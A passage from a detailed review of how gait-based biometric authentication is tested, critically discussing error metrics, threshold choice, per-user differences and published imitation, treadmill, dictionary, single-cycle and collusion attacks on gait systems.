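The problem affects at least one gait study described above. Kumar and colleagues trained each user's classifier on all 54 other participants, so none of them could serve as an unseen stranger, and the reported 6% FAR is probably too low. A baseline that is too low also distorts the imitation result. If the strangers were in the training data and the imitators were not, the system will accept imitators more often than strangers even if their imitation is useless, and the tester will attribute the difference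 to the imitators' skill.

One remedy is to retrain the model for every attacker without that person's data, as Eberz does. A tester can also set aside a group who appear only in training, or use a one-class model.

### Fixing the threshold in advance

A device needs a threshold before the first stranger picks it up, but a researcher can find the EER threshold only after seeing all the test scores. BEAT's project report *Metrics for the evaluation of biometric performance* separates performance assessed a priori from performance assessed a posteriori, and the EER belongs to the second kind. It tends to understate the error to expect in use, especially when every user gets a personal threshold. A stricter test sets the threshold on separate data, freezes it and reports the resulting FAR and FRR.

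Ranking systems by EER can also put them in the wrong order. In *Robust Performance Metrics for Authentication Systems*, Sugrim, Liu and colleagues (2019) describe a developer who can tolerate a FAR of 10%. One system has an EER of 19.8% and another 18.5%, so the second looks slightly better. At a FAR of 10%, however, the first accepts its owner 80% of the time and the second only 60%. They reviewed 35 recent systems and found that seven papers compared performance directly on single figures of this kind.

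They recommend publishing the curve of error rates over all thresholds, together with a histogram of the scores of owners and strangers. In an imitation test, a tester can add the imitators' scores to the histogram to see whether the failed attempts fell far short or would have succeeded at a slightly lower threshold.

### A worked case with 24 headset users

*When (Inter)actions Speak Louder Than (Pass)words* (Jeon, Lim and Kim, 2025) took more care than most studies. It recruited 24 people at a university. Wearing a virtual-reality headset, they grabbed virtual balls, pointed a ray at distant ones and typed sentences on a floating keyboard. They did this in three sessions, with 30 minutes between the first two and at least three days before the third.

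Four participants of different heights acted as reference users. Every model's training data included their recordings as examples of how other people move, and none of the four took part in the test. A manufacturer could load such recordings onto a headset before selling it. Each of the other 20 participants then took a turn as the owner, with the remaining 19 as strangers whose recordings were not in that model's training data.

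With one enrolment session, the model was trained on session 1 and tested on sessions 2 and 3. With two, it was trained on sessions 1 and 2 and tested only on session 3. The table gives the median EER across users, with the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the users' results) in brackets. The last two columns give an earlier method's results on the same data.

| Task | One session | Two sessions | Earlier method, one session | Earlier method, two sessions |
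|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grabbing | 3.9% (11.3) | 0.8% (1.8) | 48.5% | 36.5% |
| Pointing | 7.4% (11.1) | 2.5% (7.0) | 47.3% | 32.2% |
| Typing | 3.6% (5.6) | 0.8% (3.4) | 50.6% | 38.8% |

The second session does seem to help, but the reason is less clear. It added a second occasion, but it also doubled the owner's training data and changed the test set. The new test set should have been harder, since all its data came from at least three days later. Both enrolment sessions took place on the same day, and Jeon and colleagues did not test over weeks or months, when the decline that Miller and colleagues measured would matter more.

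Each owner made 30 grabbing attempts in the final session, so a single rejection gives an FRR of 3.3%. The test therefore could not measure an FRR of 0.8%, the EER reported for one user.

The paper's headline error rates are lower still, at 0.4% for grabbing, 2.6% for pointing and 0.3% for typing. Jeon and colleagues reached these rates by dropping three features and adding synthetic samples of the owner, but they compared these options on the same sessions they used to calculate the final rates. This is another form of the threshold problem, because a designer who tries several versions on the test data and keeps the best is partly selecting for luck. The figures in the table are a safer guide, though the classifier used for them was also the best of five tried on that data.

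The earlier method follows only the user's dominant hand and had a published EER below 10%. Here its EER was no better than chance with one enrolment session and 32% to 39% with two. Jeon and colleagues criticise the original evaluation for using the same people as training and test impostors, but they attribute the gap to differences in tasks, data and modelling. The method's designers built it for throwing a ball, which is a much more regular movement. The result is good evidence that an EER may not carry over to another task, but it can't be used to work out how much of the original figure came from the flawed protocol.

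Jeon and colleagues also tested human imitators, but they report no FAR for ordinary strangers at the same threshold.

### Lambs, goats and wolves

Jeon and colleagues chose medians to reduce the influence of outliers, but in a security test the outliers may be the people most at risk. For grabbing with one session, the median EER was 3.9% and the interquartile range was 11.3 points. Since an EER can't be below zero, about a quarter of the users, five of the 20, must have had an EER of at least 11.3%. For the headline typing result, the median was 0.3% and the interquartile range was 5.3 points, so about a quarter of the users had an EER of at least 5.3%.

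Doddington and colleagues described such differences between speakers in 1998 and gave the groups animal names. *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (2022), a paper on face recognition, has short definitions:

- Sheep match themselves well and others poorly.
- Goats are hard for the system to recognise, so they raise the FRR.
- Lambs are easy to impersonate.
- Wolves are good at impersonating lambs.

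In a zero-effort test, wolves are people whose ordinary movements happen to resemble somebody else's. An EER cannot separate lambs, who are easy to impersonate, from goats, whom the system often fails to recognize, because it combines false accepts and false rejects. To tell them apart, a tester needs the FAR for every attacker-victim pair, in a grid with one row per victim and one column per attacker. Only two of the 25 papers in Eberz's survey included such a grid.

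In Eberz's data, the average error rate hides much higher rates for some pairs of people. Fourteen people walked along a path with a phone strapped to the lower leg, and the mean EER was 8.4%. In the worst pair, the system accepted one walker as another 96% of the time. In a second gait data set, with 24 people, it accepted the wrong person every time in 12% of the pairs. That system performed poorly overall, with an EER of 28.4%, possibly because people walked more slowly in the training data than in the test. For swipes, the system accepted the wrong person only 40% of the time in the worst pair.

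How false accepts are spread across strangers matters most for a system that keeps checking the user. A FAR of 10% can mean that every stranger passes one check in ten and soon gets caught, or that one stranger in ten passes every check and is never caught.

Eberz proposes reporting the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when all pairs contribute equally to the errors and approaches 1 when a few pairs cause nearly all of them. Sugrim and colleagues reject a different quantity, also called the Gini coefficient, because it is only a conversion of the area under the error curve. Eberz's coefficient measures how unevenly the errors are distributed across pairs, which the area under the curve does not measure.

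Eberz's results support a better objection to the coefficient. Removing pupil size from an eye-movement system lowered it from 0.92 to 0.77, which Eberz reads as fewer persistent errors. Yet the share of pairs in which the attacker always got in rose from 2% to 9%. The errors were more evenly spread because there were more of them across the pairs. A tester should therefore publish the grid, or at least the worst pair and the share of pairs above a stated FAR, and treat the coefficient as a supplement.

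*The Biometric Menagerie* (2012), which deals with iris recognition, argues that the labels should apply to stored templates rather than people, because the system compares templates. This matters in practice for movement, since someone may look like a lamb only because they enrolled on an unusual day or gave too little data. The spread between users in Jeon and colleagues' grabbing task shrank from 11.3 to 1.8 points with a second session, which fits that explanation. A tester can check by enrolling the apparent lambs again.

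A lamb in the baseline is also not necessarily the easiest person to imitate on purpose. An unusual walk might never be matched by a stranger walking normally, yet be simple to copy for someone who has noticed what is unusual about it. Victims for an imitation test should therefore come from the whole range of baseline results. Before practicing, each imitator should also make some attempts against the assigned victim with their own ordinary movements, so that the tester knows how often they would succeed without imitation.

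## Testing with people who imitate a walk unaided

Papers on gait authentication often state in passing that a walk is hard to copy and tend to cite the same few experiments. Most of these took place between 2006 and 2010 at or near Gjøvik University College in Norway, with imitators who had no treadmill or other machine to guide their steps. These studies share supervisors and co-authors, so they are less independent than they appear when cited together.

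### Pairs of friends and colleagues

For *Spoof Attacks on Gait Authentication System* (2007), Gafurov, Snekkenes and Bours attached an accelerometer to the hips of 100 people and recorded 760 walks. When people walked normally, the EER was about 13%. For the imitation test, which Gafurov and Snekkenes describe in more detail, 90 people formed 45 pairs of friends, classmates or colleagues. Partners were the same sex and similar in age, height and weight. Each person studied the other's walk and made four attempts to copy it. They had no training and knew only that the system measured the acceleration of normal walking.

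The system accepted these imitators about as often as it accepted strangers walking normally. Imitators did slightly worse in a 2006 experiment by Gafurov, Snekkenes and Buvarp. According to Stang's summary in *Gait analysis* (2007), their walks differed more from the victim's, on average, than strangers' ordinary walks did, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0005).

In the larger experiment, all the imitators had partners of their own sex, while the strangers in the baseline seem to have included both sexes. This weakens the comparison, because Gafurov and Snekkenes also found that the system more often confused people of the same sex, even when nobody was imitating anyone. The imitators should therefore have had a small advantage before they changed anything about their walk. If so, equal acceptance rates may mean that imitation slightly reduced their chances of being accepted.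 Testing each imitator in their normal walk, as recommended above, would have shown whether it did.

A person who already walked like the victim was a greater risk. Gafurov and Snekkenes compared each person's ordinary walk only with that of the most similar other person in the database, and the FAR rose enough for them to call this a serious threat. Some increase was inevitable because they picked the closest of up to 99 possible victims. The attack therefore suits someone who is willing to break into any account, or a gang that can choose which member to send. The attacker also needs recordings to find out whose walk is closest.

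The claim about imitation became firmer as the group repeated it. In 2007, Gafurov and colleagues wrote that a minimal-effort attack "does not necessarily improve" an impostor's chances. *Performance and Security Analysis of Gait-based User Authentication* (Gafurov, 2008) states that it does not help. Both statements are about amateurs with four attempts, at the minimal-effort grade described earlier, and neither covers what practice might achieve.

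### Thirteen men and a screen

Stang gave imitators much more information. Thirteen men each put a sensor in their right trouser pocket and walked towards a large screen, which showed the acceleration curves of the target walk and drew their own over them as they moved. After five seconds, each man saw a score from 0 to 100. He never saw the target walk itself. Each man tried each of five patterns 15 times, including two slow steps, a fast shuffle and Stang's own natural walk. The whole session took 20 to 30 minutes.

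Seven of the 13 scored above 50 at least once when they imitated Stang's natural walk, and Stang concluded that it seemed rather easy to learn to walk like another person. Three of the seven passed once, two twice, one three times and one nine times, for a total of 19 of 195 attempts, or about 10%. Without the man who passed nine times, the rate falls to 10 of 180, or just under 6%. Stang suspected that he was a wolf, since he also did well on two of the other patterns.

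A threshold score of 50 did little to stop imitators. Stang chose it after walking 150 times and scoring each walk against a recording of his own walk. His median score was 50.7, so a system with this threshold would reject its owner about half the time.

The scoring method explains some of this. The score was the absolute value of the correlation between the two acceleration curves, multiplied by 100. Correlation measures how closely two curves rise and fall together. Stang's software did not align the curves before comparing them, so even the owner scored badly if he set off slightly early or late. *Gait Mimicking* (Mjaaland, 2009), a master's thesis that followed up Stang's experiment, reports that some participants found it easy to beat the thresholds just by timing their footsteps. Correlation also ignores the size of a movement, so a soft step and a heavy one can score the same if their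 timing matches. Because the score used the absolute value, a curve that fell wherever the target rose would also score well.

The evidence of learning is also mixed. Over the 15 attempts, scores above 40 became clearly more common and scores above 50 slightly more common, while scores above 60 became rarer. When imitating Stang's natural walk, six of the 13 men showed no improvement or got worse. Mjaaland objects that Stang judged these trends by the slope of a line and did not test whether they could be due to chance.

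More seriously, Stang had no zero-effort impostors. The reported EER of 26% comes from comparing Stang's own walks with the imitators' attempts. Stang did not measure how often the same 13 men would have passed by walking normally, so the experiment cannot show that imitation helped. The imitators also had only one natural walk to copy, and it may have been unusually easy to copy.

### Seven imitators and the plateau

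Mjaaland wanted to give imitators enough practice for any learning to show. Fifty people first walked ten times each along a 20.5-metre indoor course with a sensor on the belt. The software averaged the gait cycles in each walk and compared the averages by dynamic time warping. The EER was 6.2% at a distance threshold of 8.64, which an imitator had to get below.

One of the 50, a 41-year-old man with a steady walk, served as the victim. Six others trained to imitate him in five sessions of about an hour each, spread over just under two weeks. They studied videos of themselves and of him, received coaching and saw their distances after each round of walks. In one session he walked in front of them. A seventh imitator trained for about ten hours a week for six weeks and recorded 168 walks.

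The table uses Mjaaland's labels for the imitators. A01 is the one who trained for six weeks.

| Imitator | Normal walk before training | Closest single walk in training | Estimated plateau (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A03 | 7.6 | 9.2 | 10.5 (8.4 to 12.7) |
| A04 | 13.4 | 7.2 | 14.8 (−37.6 to 67.2) |
| A18 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 8.2 (6.6 to 9.8) |
| A21 | 12.1 | 9.3 | 13.2 (9.9 to 16.5) |
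| A38 | 19.3 | 7.8 | 13.4 (10.9 to 15.8) |
| A41 | 12.6 | 7.6 | no meaningful value |
| A01 | 11.0 | 9.8 | 14.3 (11.8 to 16.8) |

The plateau in the last column is Mjaaland's name for a personal limit that pulls imitators back whenever they try to improve further. If the limit lies well above the threshold, the attack fails however long the imitator trains. To estimate it, Mjaaland fitted a curve to each person's distances, where X is the number of the walk and Y the predicted distance:

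Y = β₁ + β₂e^(β₃/X)

As X grows, β₃/X approaches zero and the exponential approaches 1, so the curve levels off at β₁ + β₂. For A03 this is 12.56 − 2.05, or about 10.5.

Mjaaland (2010), in *The Plateau*, attributes the limit to the way the parts of a walk depend on each other. People can adopt a single detail, but if they change several at once, the walk tends to become uneven and mechanical. In the thesis, A04 tried to copy the victim's arm swing and moved his right arm forward with his right leg. Others forgot what had worked in an earlier session, or could not keep several corrections in mind at once. A01 found a walk that lowered the distance, but could not reproduce it the next day. The distances then varied widely, sometimes exceeding 20.

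Practice can make an imitation worse. An untrained walk is at least regular, and some of its features may already resemble the victim's. When the imitator corrects one feature, others change with it, including ones that used to match. Mjaaland suggests that people whose walk starts out similar to the victim's tend to become less similar, while people who start far off have more to gain from almost any change.

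The statistical case for a fixed limit is much weaker. Mjaaland chose this type of curve partly because it levels off, so the fit will produce a plateau whether or not the imitator has one. The result is informative only if the estimate is precise, and the estimates for two of the seven imitators are useless. A04's interval includes negative distances, which are impossible, and his estimated plateau of 14.8 is well above the average of about 11.4 for his walks. A41's curve levels off at about −686 because he suddenly improved in the final session and the training stopped there. Mjaaland admits that A41 may have broken through one plateau on the way to a lower one. He is nevertheless confident that three or four years of training would change little, but six weeks of training is weak evidence for that.

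Another, simpler explanation for why the closest starter got worse and the furthest got better is that the starting distances came from a single occasion, and an extreme first measurement is usually followed by a less extreme one. When A03 went back to walking normally in the first training session, his distance was 12.7, compared with 7.6 the week before. A38's walk had varied a great deal on the first day, and Mjaaland wonders whether her walk was closer to the victim's all along. The experiment had no control group that came to the same sessions and walked normally, which would have shown how much of the change was due to training.

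Mjaaland counts only A18 as a threat, because only his plateau, or long-run average, lies below the threshold. But a single accepted walk can unlock a phone. The third column of the table shows that four of the six people who trained for two weeks produced at least one walk that the system would have accepted. A tester who counted the imitators accepted at least once would report four of seven, while Mjaaland concludes that imitation is close to impossible.

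The result also depends heavily on the threshold. A threshold of 7 would have kept every imitator out and usually still let the victim in, since his own walks were only 4.4 apart on average. Mjaaland expects better systems to have stricter thresholds, so he isn't worried about the one successful imitator. But a threshold that suits a steady walker may not suit other people. A04's normal walks were 7.6 apart on average and A38's were 8.3, so the same threshold would often have locked them out of their own phones.

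### Five mime artists

The students and college staff in these experiments may have lacked a talent for imitation. One of them, A21, told Mjaaland that he was no dancer. To test more skilled imitators, Muaaz and Mayrhofer (2017), in *Smartphone-Based Gait Recognition*, recruited five trained mime artists to imitate four victims. The mimes rehearsed and then received live feedback on their attempts, but they failed to authenticate as their victims. Kumar and colleagues note that most imitation studies have found gait hard to copy, even for trained actors, and attribute this to the imitators' own physical and psychological limits.

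The mimes' failure is better evidence than failure by amateurs, but mimes learn to make a movement recognisable to an audience. Someone can look very like the victim from across a room and still put the foot down with a different force, which the phone in the pocket will register. The experiment is a good test of whether stage skill works against a sensor, but it is less informative about people who are good at responding to numerical feedback, like the man who passed Stang's threshold nine times.

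Five mimes is also a small sample. If 45% of all such mimes could get in, a random group of five would still all fail about 5% of the time. The experiment makes it unlikely that most mimes can get in, but it can't rule out that a substantial minority can.

### From a few failures to gait in general

Together, Stang, Mjaaland, and Muaaz and Mayrhofer tested 25 imitators against six victims. The 2007 experiment had many more pairs but hardly any practice. No study combined many victims with serious training, and supporting a claim about gait in general requires both. Some people are much easier to imitate than others, and a tester who uses only one victim can easily miss those people.

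Gafurov and colleagues, Stang and Mjaaland also all tested the same kind of system, one that compares a new signal with a stored one using a distance or a correlation. Mjaaland warns that the results may not hold for other methods of analysis, such as one based on the signal's frequencies. A trained classifier could be harder to fool because it uses many features at once, or easier if it relies on a few that are easy to copy, so a tester cannot take results for one kind of system as evidence about the other.

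In the experiments, people who watched a friend walk and copied what they saw gained no measurable advantage against a hip sensor, and a few hours of coaching did not make most people reliable imitators of one particular man. These results are reassuring about a casual thief, but much less so about someone who can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

### Later tests

*Human-Based Fraudulent Attempts on Gait Based Profiles* (Abdrabou, Sherif and colleagues, 2018) reports a very different result from imitators with little preparation. Thirty people enrolled by walking down a hallway with a phone in the right trouser pocket. Another 15 people, each chosen to match one victim's height and build, studied videos of that victim, filmed from three angles, for as long as they liked. Each imitator then made three attempts. The system accepted 37.8% of these attempts and rejected 22.3% of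 the owners' own.

Abdrabou and colleagues describe this as 37.8% of the attackers, but 37.8% of 15 is not a whole number of people. It corresponds to 17 of the 45 attempts. Each imitator had three attempts, to mimic a phone that locks after the third failure, so at least six of the 15 must have got in, and possibly all of them did. The owner of such a phone needs to know what share of imitators get in within three attempts, which could be anywhere from 40% to 100%.

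The threshold came from preliminary trials in which owners almost always passed and imitators usually failed. It separated the two groups much less well in the main test.

They give no FAR for zero-effort impostors, so the effect of the videos is as uncertain as that of Stang's screen. The system rejected more than a fifth of its owners' attempts and accepted 37.8% of the imitators', so it may simply be bad at telling people apart. People of the victim's height and build might have been accepted nearly as often without watching anything. In the abstract they call imitation a potentially huge threat, but in the discussion they call the 37.8% acceptable under extreme conditions. Owners have reason to worry whether or not the videos helped, but designers need to know the cause, since recognizing strangers and resisting imitation may require different changes.

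The newest error rates, reported by Al-Naffakh and colleagues in 2025 and Hizeh and colleagues in 2026, come from people going about their normal activities, so they describe the baseline and not resistance to imitation. SyncGait, a recent gait system, is more relevant to tests of countermeasures. Other researchers have given the imitator more help, such as the treadmill used in *Treadmill Assisted Gait Spoofing (TAGS)* (2020). Gafurov and colleagues identified the closest-person risk in 2007, and the collection of recorded walks that Kumar and colleagues assembled turns it into a practical method of attack.

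## Testing with treadmills, feedback and collections of recorded walks

Some of the people who tried to copy Mjaaland's victim came to look almost exactly like him, but their sensor data stayed far from his. *Treadmill Assisted Gait Spoofing (TAGS)*, by Kumar, Isik and Phoha, uses this result to explain why the early attacks failed. Those attacks assumed that walks which look alike produce similar readings, and that people can learn a walk and repeat it at will. *Treadmill Attack on Gait-based Authentication Systems* (2015), by Kumar, Phoha and Jain, had already dropped the first assumption and used a treadmill to help the imitator repeat a walk steadily. The imitator tried to match the features that the software computes from each window of sensor data, and did not have to look like the victim.

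Earlier studies had also given imitators feedback. Stang's imitators followed acceleration curves without ever seeing the victim, and Mjaaland's saw a distance after each round of walks. But a curve or a single distance only shows people that their walk is wrong, not how to correct it. In the treadmill studies, software compared the imitator's features with the victim's and translated the difference into advice about speed, step length, step width or thigh lift. This advice addresses two complaints from Mjaaland's imitators, who could not attend to several corrections at once and forgot what had worked the day before.

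### One imitator and 18 victims

Eighteen people walked up and down a corridor for about two minutes with a phone in the right trouser pocket, and repeated this two or three days later. Each person's classifier was trained on data from the first session and tested on data from the second. One imitator, who had access to sensor recordings of all 18 victims, then imitated them in turn. He or she made three final attempts per victim, which yielded about 66 ten-second windows for each.

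In the 2015 study, the authentication systems used only the accelerometer and a fixed set of 17 features, and the imitator trained on the same set. A table in *TAGS* gives a mean FAR over five classifiers of 5.7% for strangers and 38.3% for the imitator. The paper's text gives 43.66% for the imitator, which may not be an average over all five, since it is close to the table's figure for the worst-affected classifier, 43.55%.

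For the 2020 follow-up, Kumar, Isik and Phoha used the same recordings to test different authentication systems. They tried six classifiers with every combination of the phone's four data streams, and used software to select the 30 most useful features for each user. The mean FAR rose from 4% for strangers to 26% for the imitator, and the HTER from 7% to 18%. The results show that the attack does not depend on one system design, but because the imitator, victims and walks were the same as before, they can't show that anyone else could carry it out.

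The shared recordings allow a direct comparison between the two designs. With the accelerometer alone and the same five classifiers, the imitator's acceptance rate fell from 38.3% to 22.9%, which suggests that knowing the features helps an attacker. But the newer systems also used more features and chose them separately for each user, so the attacker's ignorance of the features may explain only part of the drop.

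The most useful result for a tester is that the classifier with the lowest error rates against strangers was also the easiest to imitate, so a buyer who chose by FAR against strangers would have picked it. This was the nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new window according to the training windows most similar to it. Its mean FAR against strangers was 2%, but it accepted 41% of the imitator's windows, while four of the other five classifiers accepted 21% or 22% and the fifth 28%. With the accelerometer, gyroscope and magnetometer together, the nearest-neighbour models accepted 0% of strangers' windows (after rounding) and 52% of the imitator's. A likely reason is that this method only checks whether a window is closer to the victim's data or to the strangers'. A window unlike anything the victim ever produced can still be accepted if the strangers' data are even further away.

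Results also varied widely between victims. The imitator passed 61% of windows against one victim, 29% against another and none against a third. *TAGS* relates these rates to how much the imitator's values for each feature overlap with the victim's. It divides the range of a feature into *n* intervals and computes the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

BC = √(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + … + √(pₙqₙ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the victim's values that fall in interval *i*, and qᵢ is the imitator's share. The coefficient is 0 if the two never fall in the same interval and 1 if their distributions are identical. For example, if the victim's values are split evenly between two intervals and all of the imitator's are in the first, the coefficient is √(0.5 × 1) + √(0.5 × 0), or about 0.71. The median over the 30 features was 0.63 for the victim with 61%, 0.32 for the one with 29% and 0 for the one with none. Three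 victims chosen as examples do not establish a rule, but a tester can use the coefficient to identify which features an imitator failed to match.

### What one imitator can show

A single imitator is enough to refute the claim that nobody can get past a gait authenticator by imitation. It takes many more to estimate how common such people are. All 18 attacker-victim pairs share the same attacker, so the 26% reflects that person's abilities as much as the weakness of the systems. Another imitator might have managed 5% or 50%. (Even the number of imitators is not quite settled in the literature. Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *One Cycle Attack*, describe the 2015 study as having two, while the later papers from Kumar's group say one.)

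The imitator could copy mostly victims of similar build. Training met its target in fewer than ten rounds of feedback for some victims, but still had not after forty for others. The two groups differed mainly in how close the victims' height and weight were to the imitator's. *TAGS* concludes that imitators of similar build would probably do better. This is plausible, but with only one imitator, we can't separate the effect of build from that of anything else the easier victims had in common. In the larger experiment described next, physical resemblance gave no clear advantage.

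Imitation also doesn't account for all of the rise from 4% to 26%. The strangers in the baseline had supplied training data and the imitator had not, which favours the imitator even if the imitation is poor. The imitator's own ordinary walk would have been a better baseline.

A lock can require several matching windows in a row, so an imitator who matches 26% of windows may open fewer than 26% of locks. *TAGS* gives the example of a car whose doors open only after five consecutive matches. If the windows were independent, an imitator with a 26% chance on each would succeed about once in 840 tries. Against the victim with 61%, the imitator would succeed about once in 12, so a rule that looks very safe on average can still leave a few owners badly exposed. Both chances are probably higher in practice, because neighbouring windows overlap and tend to resemble each other.

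### Nine people and 178 recorded walks

Training someone to walk like a particular victim is slow, and for some victims it fails. In 2023, Kumar and colleagues instead recorded a wide range of walks and then looked for one that a given victim's system would accept. They call the collection a dictionary, after attacks that try a prepared list of likely passwords.

Nine people of different sex, age, height, weight and waist size walked on a treadmill, varying their speed, step length, step width and thigh lift. They produced 178 patterns of at least 100 steps each. Six people produced 21 patterns each, one produced 20 and two produced 16 each. The same adjustment affected them differently. As walking speed increased, the number of peaks in the signal on one axis tended to rise for one person (a correlation of 0.70) and fall for another (−0.75). A collection from one versatile walker would therefore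 contain a much narrower range of patterns.

The targets were the 55 users described at the beginning. Each user had 75 models, one for each combination of five classifiers and 15 sets of sensors. The researchers ran every pattern against every model, about 734,000 pairings in all. When they counted only the most successful pattern in each case, the mean FAR rose from 6% to 59% and the mean HTER from 10% to 37%. Support vector machines, which place the boundary between two groups as far as possible from the examples on either side, were the most resistant classifiers, but their FAR still rose from 5% to 53%.

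Readers could easily quote another set of figures in the paper by mistake. In their review of related work, Kumar and colleagues write that the attack raised the average FAR to between 32% and 40%, but those numbers match the averages for the five classifiers in their table of HTERs. An attack doesn't change how often the system rejects its owner, so the HTER rises only half as much as the FAR. The mistaken figures understate the reported FAR by 19 to 28 percentage points, depending on the classifier.

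### How far the 59% can be trusted

The 59% applies to an attacker who knows which of the 178 patterns works best against each victim. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a practical attacker would need a way to estimate this. Their attacker would choose the pattern closest to a recording of the victim's walk. The classifier may accept a different pattern more often, and their exhaustive search does not measure how much choosing the closest one would reduce the attacker's success. An attacker could not try every pattern in turn on a phone that locks after a few failures.

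The comparison with 6% is also unfair, because that figure is an average over all the strangers, while the 59% comes from the best of 178 patterns. Picking the best of many results raises the rate even when nobody is imitating anyone. A fair comparison would use the most successful of the 54 ordinary strangers for each victim. That rate might also be high, as it was for the worst pair of walkers in Eberz's data. Without this baseline, a tester cannot tell how much the treadmill variations contributed and how much came from having many walks to choose from. For some users, though, several patterns beat the ordinary FAR, so the attack on them does not depend on a single lucky match.

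Nobody in the experiment tried to walk like any of the victims. The patterns are real human walks, which makes them better evidence than synthetic data, but the researchers passed them to the models as recordings. The case for live use depends on people being able to repeat a pattern on request. To support it, Kumar and colleagues compared accelerometer readings on one axis. Windows recorded at different times with the same short-step setting had distributions that overlapped by 86% on average, compared with 67% to 76% between short steps and other step lengths. The settings clearly make a difference, but a classifier uses many features at once, and Mjaaland's most persistent imitator could not reproduce his best walk the next day. A convincing live test would bring the chosen walkers back on another day, put the victim's phone in their pockets and count how often the system accepted them.

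For 11 of the 55 users, none of the 178 patterns raised the FAR above its ordinary level when the system used support vector machines with accelerometer data alone. Kumar and colleagues offer two explanations. These users may be "doves", a later addition to the menagerie of sheep and wolves, whom a system recognises easily and seldom confuses with anyone. Or nine walkers may be too few to include anyone who walks much like them. Doves would remain fairly safe against a larger collection of walks, but users who were safe only because the collection was small would not.

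### Whether more sensors help

Both experiments also tested a defense in which the phone checks more than its accelerometer. The table compares the accelerometer alone with all four of the phone's data streams together. The dictionary rows again use the most successful pattern for each user.

| Test | Accelerometer: strangers accepted | Accelerometer: attack accepted | All four: strangers accepted | All four: attack accepted |
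|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treadmill, mean of six classifiers | 4% | 24% | 2% | 24% |
| Treadmill, nearest neighbour | 3% | 32% | 0% | 48% |
| Treadmill, support vector machine | 3% | 21% | 0% | 15% |
| Dictionary, mean of five classifiers | 5% | 56% | 3% | 52% |
| Dictionary, nearest neighbour | 4% | 61% | 2% | 54% |
| Dictionary, support vector machine | 4% | 47% | 2% | 46% |

Adding sensors roughly halved the rate at which the systems accepted strangers, but on average it did little or nothing to stop the attacks. In the treadmill test, it made nearest-neighbour models considerably worse at resisting them. This is probably partly because all the sensors are in one phone, in one pocket, and measure the movement of the same leg. An attacker who imitates that movement correctly will match the expected readings from several sensors at once.

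Adding sensors helped some users but made others easier to imitate. With all four data streams and support vector machines, the number of users whom no dictionary pattern affected rose from 11 to 18. The other 37 all had a FAR of at least 50%, including three who were unaffected when the system used only the accelerometer. How hard a user is to imitate therefore depends partly on the model, and a tester who changes the sensors has to repeat the imitation test for every user, including those who were safe before.

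Authentication using the magnetometer alone accepted 13% of strangers and 82% of the best dictionary patterns, the worst result of any sensor combination. Some of the 82% may reflect where people walked rather than how they walked. A magnetometer responds to the surrounding magnetic field and the direction the phone points, as well as to gait, and the victims walked up and down a corridor while the nine walkers stayed in one place on a treadmill. Recording both groups in the same place would show whether the difference in location affected the result.

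Both papers suggest combining devices instead, for example a phone with a watch and a ring, because an imitator would then have to match the movement of an arm as well as a leg. There is little evidence so far that this works. *Walk-Unlock* (2016) claims that its phone-and-watch system resists treadmill attacks, but it bases this on an analysis of how the features are correlated and did not include a treadmill trial. Its live test had one imitator and two victims.

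### Getting past the system with a single gait cycle

Zhu and colleagues consider the treadmill attack impractical because sensor data from the victim are hard to get. Their own attacker has no such data and knows only where on the body the victim carries the phone, but has a collection of other people's walks and access to a system that returns yes or no for each attempt. The systems they attacked also base each decision on a single gait cycle, which lasts about a second or less. The targets of the treadmill and dictionary attacks did not have this weakness.

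Researchers rebuilt six published types of gait authenticator and tested them on a public collection of walks by 744 people. Half the people served as victims, and the attacker used recordings of the other half. An algorithm chose which recorded gait cycle to submit next. Within 50 attempts, the attacker got past the models of 57% to 100% of victims, depending on the type of system. The two systems that resisted the attack best were variants of the same neural network designed for sequences.

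Zhu and colleagues also tested whether imitation helps. Twenty graduate students of similar height and weight took turns as the victim, with a phone tied to the lower back, while the other 19 watched and copied the walk without practising first. Using these imitations, the attacker got past 55% to 100% of users within 50 attempts, compared with 40% to 100% using the same group's ordinary walks. The gain was at most 15 percentage points for any type of system. The researchers put more weight on how quickly the attacks succeeded, since imitated walks got the attacker past 20% to 80% of users within five attempts.

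They conclude that imitation dramatically increases the attacker's chances, but the attacker could choose from 19 people's imitations and only ten people's ordinary walks. Some of the improvement may come from the larger choice, which is the same problem as in the dictionary study.

The students really walked, but the attack submitted their gait cycles to the models as data. A person can't present one isolated cycle to a phone in a pocket, so in this form it is an injection attack. Zhu and colleagues mention trained imitators and robots as other ways to deliver the chosen pattern. Their main lesson for designers is that a system that decides on one cycle can be fooled by one lucky cycle. When they built a model that judges three consecutive cycles, the attacker was accepted as only 5% to 15% of users after 50 attempts. But systems based on correlation or time warping became easier to fool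 when they compared three cycles instead of one.

### A victim who helps the attacker

In all these experiments the victim is an unwilling target. Lyu, Cai and Wang (2022), in *Continuous Authentication against Collusion Attacks*, instead assume a cooperating victim who deliberately enrols with a walk that others can reproduce. This would not help a phone thief, but an employee might use it to let a colleague sign in under the employee's name, which would concern the employer.

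The participants were 20 honour guard members of the same sex and similar age, height and weight, who already had long practice in marching alike. The researchers designed a walk between a goose step and an ordinary gait, specified it in detail and had everyone practise it for three months. Each guard then served as the victim for the other 19. A system based on time warping had an EER of 39%, not far from the 50% that guessing would give. For the goose step, the EER was about 46%.

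Lyu and colleagues compare the 39% with a baseline of 14.9%, but that baseline comes from the public collection that Zhu and colleagues also used, whose 744 subjects ranged from small children to people in their seventies. Twenty young guards of the same build would probably be harder to tell apart even if they had never trained together. A later table in the paper allows a better comparison because it includes the guards' own natural walks. A support vector machine had an EER of 8.9% on the natural walks and 10.9% on the shared walk. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, had EERs of 10.0% and 13.9%. These figures appear alongside the results for the paper's proposed defence and may reflect some of its data processing, but they suggest that the shared walk is a much smaller problem for some systems than for others.

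The experiment offers some evidence that people can learn a new walk. Unlike Mjaaland's imitators, the guards settled into a stable common gait, which Lyu and colleagues attribute to muscle memory and precise instructions. But the guards had been selected for uniform build and already drilled in marching, and the walk they learned was designed to be easy to share. Someone trying to copy the natural walk of an unsuspecting stranger would have none of these advantages.

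### No replication so far

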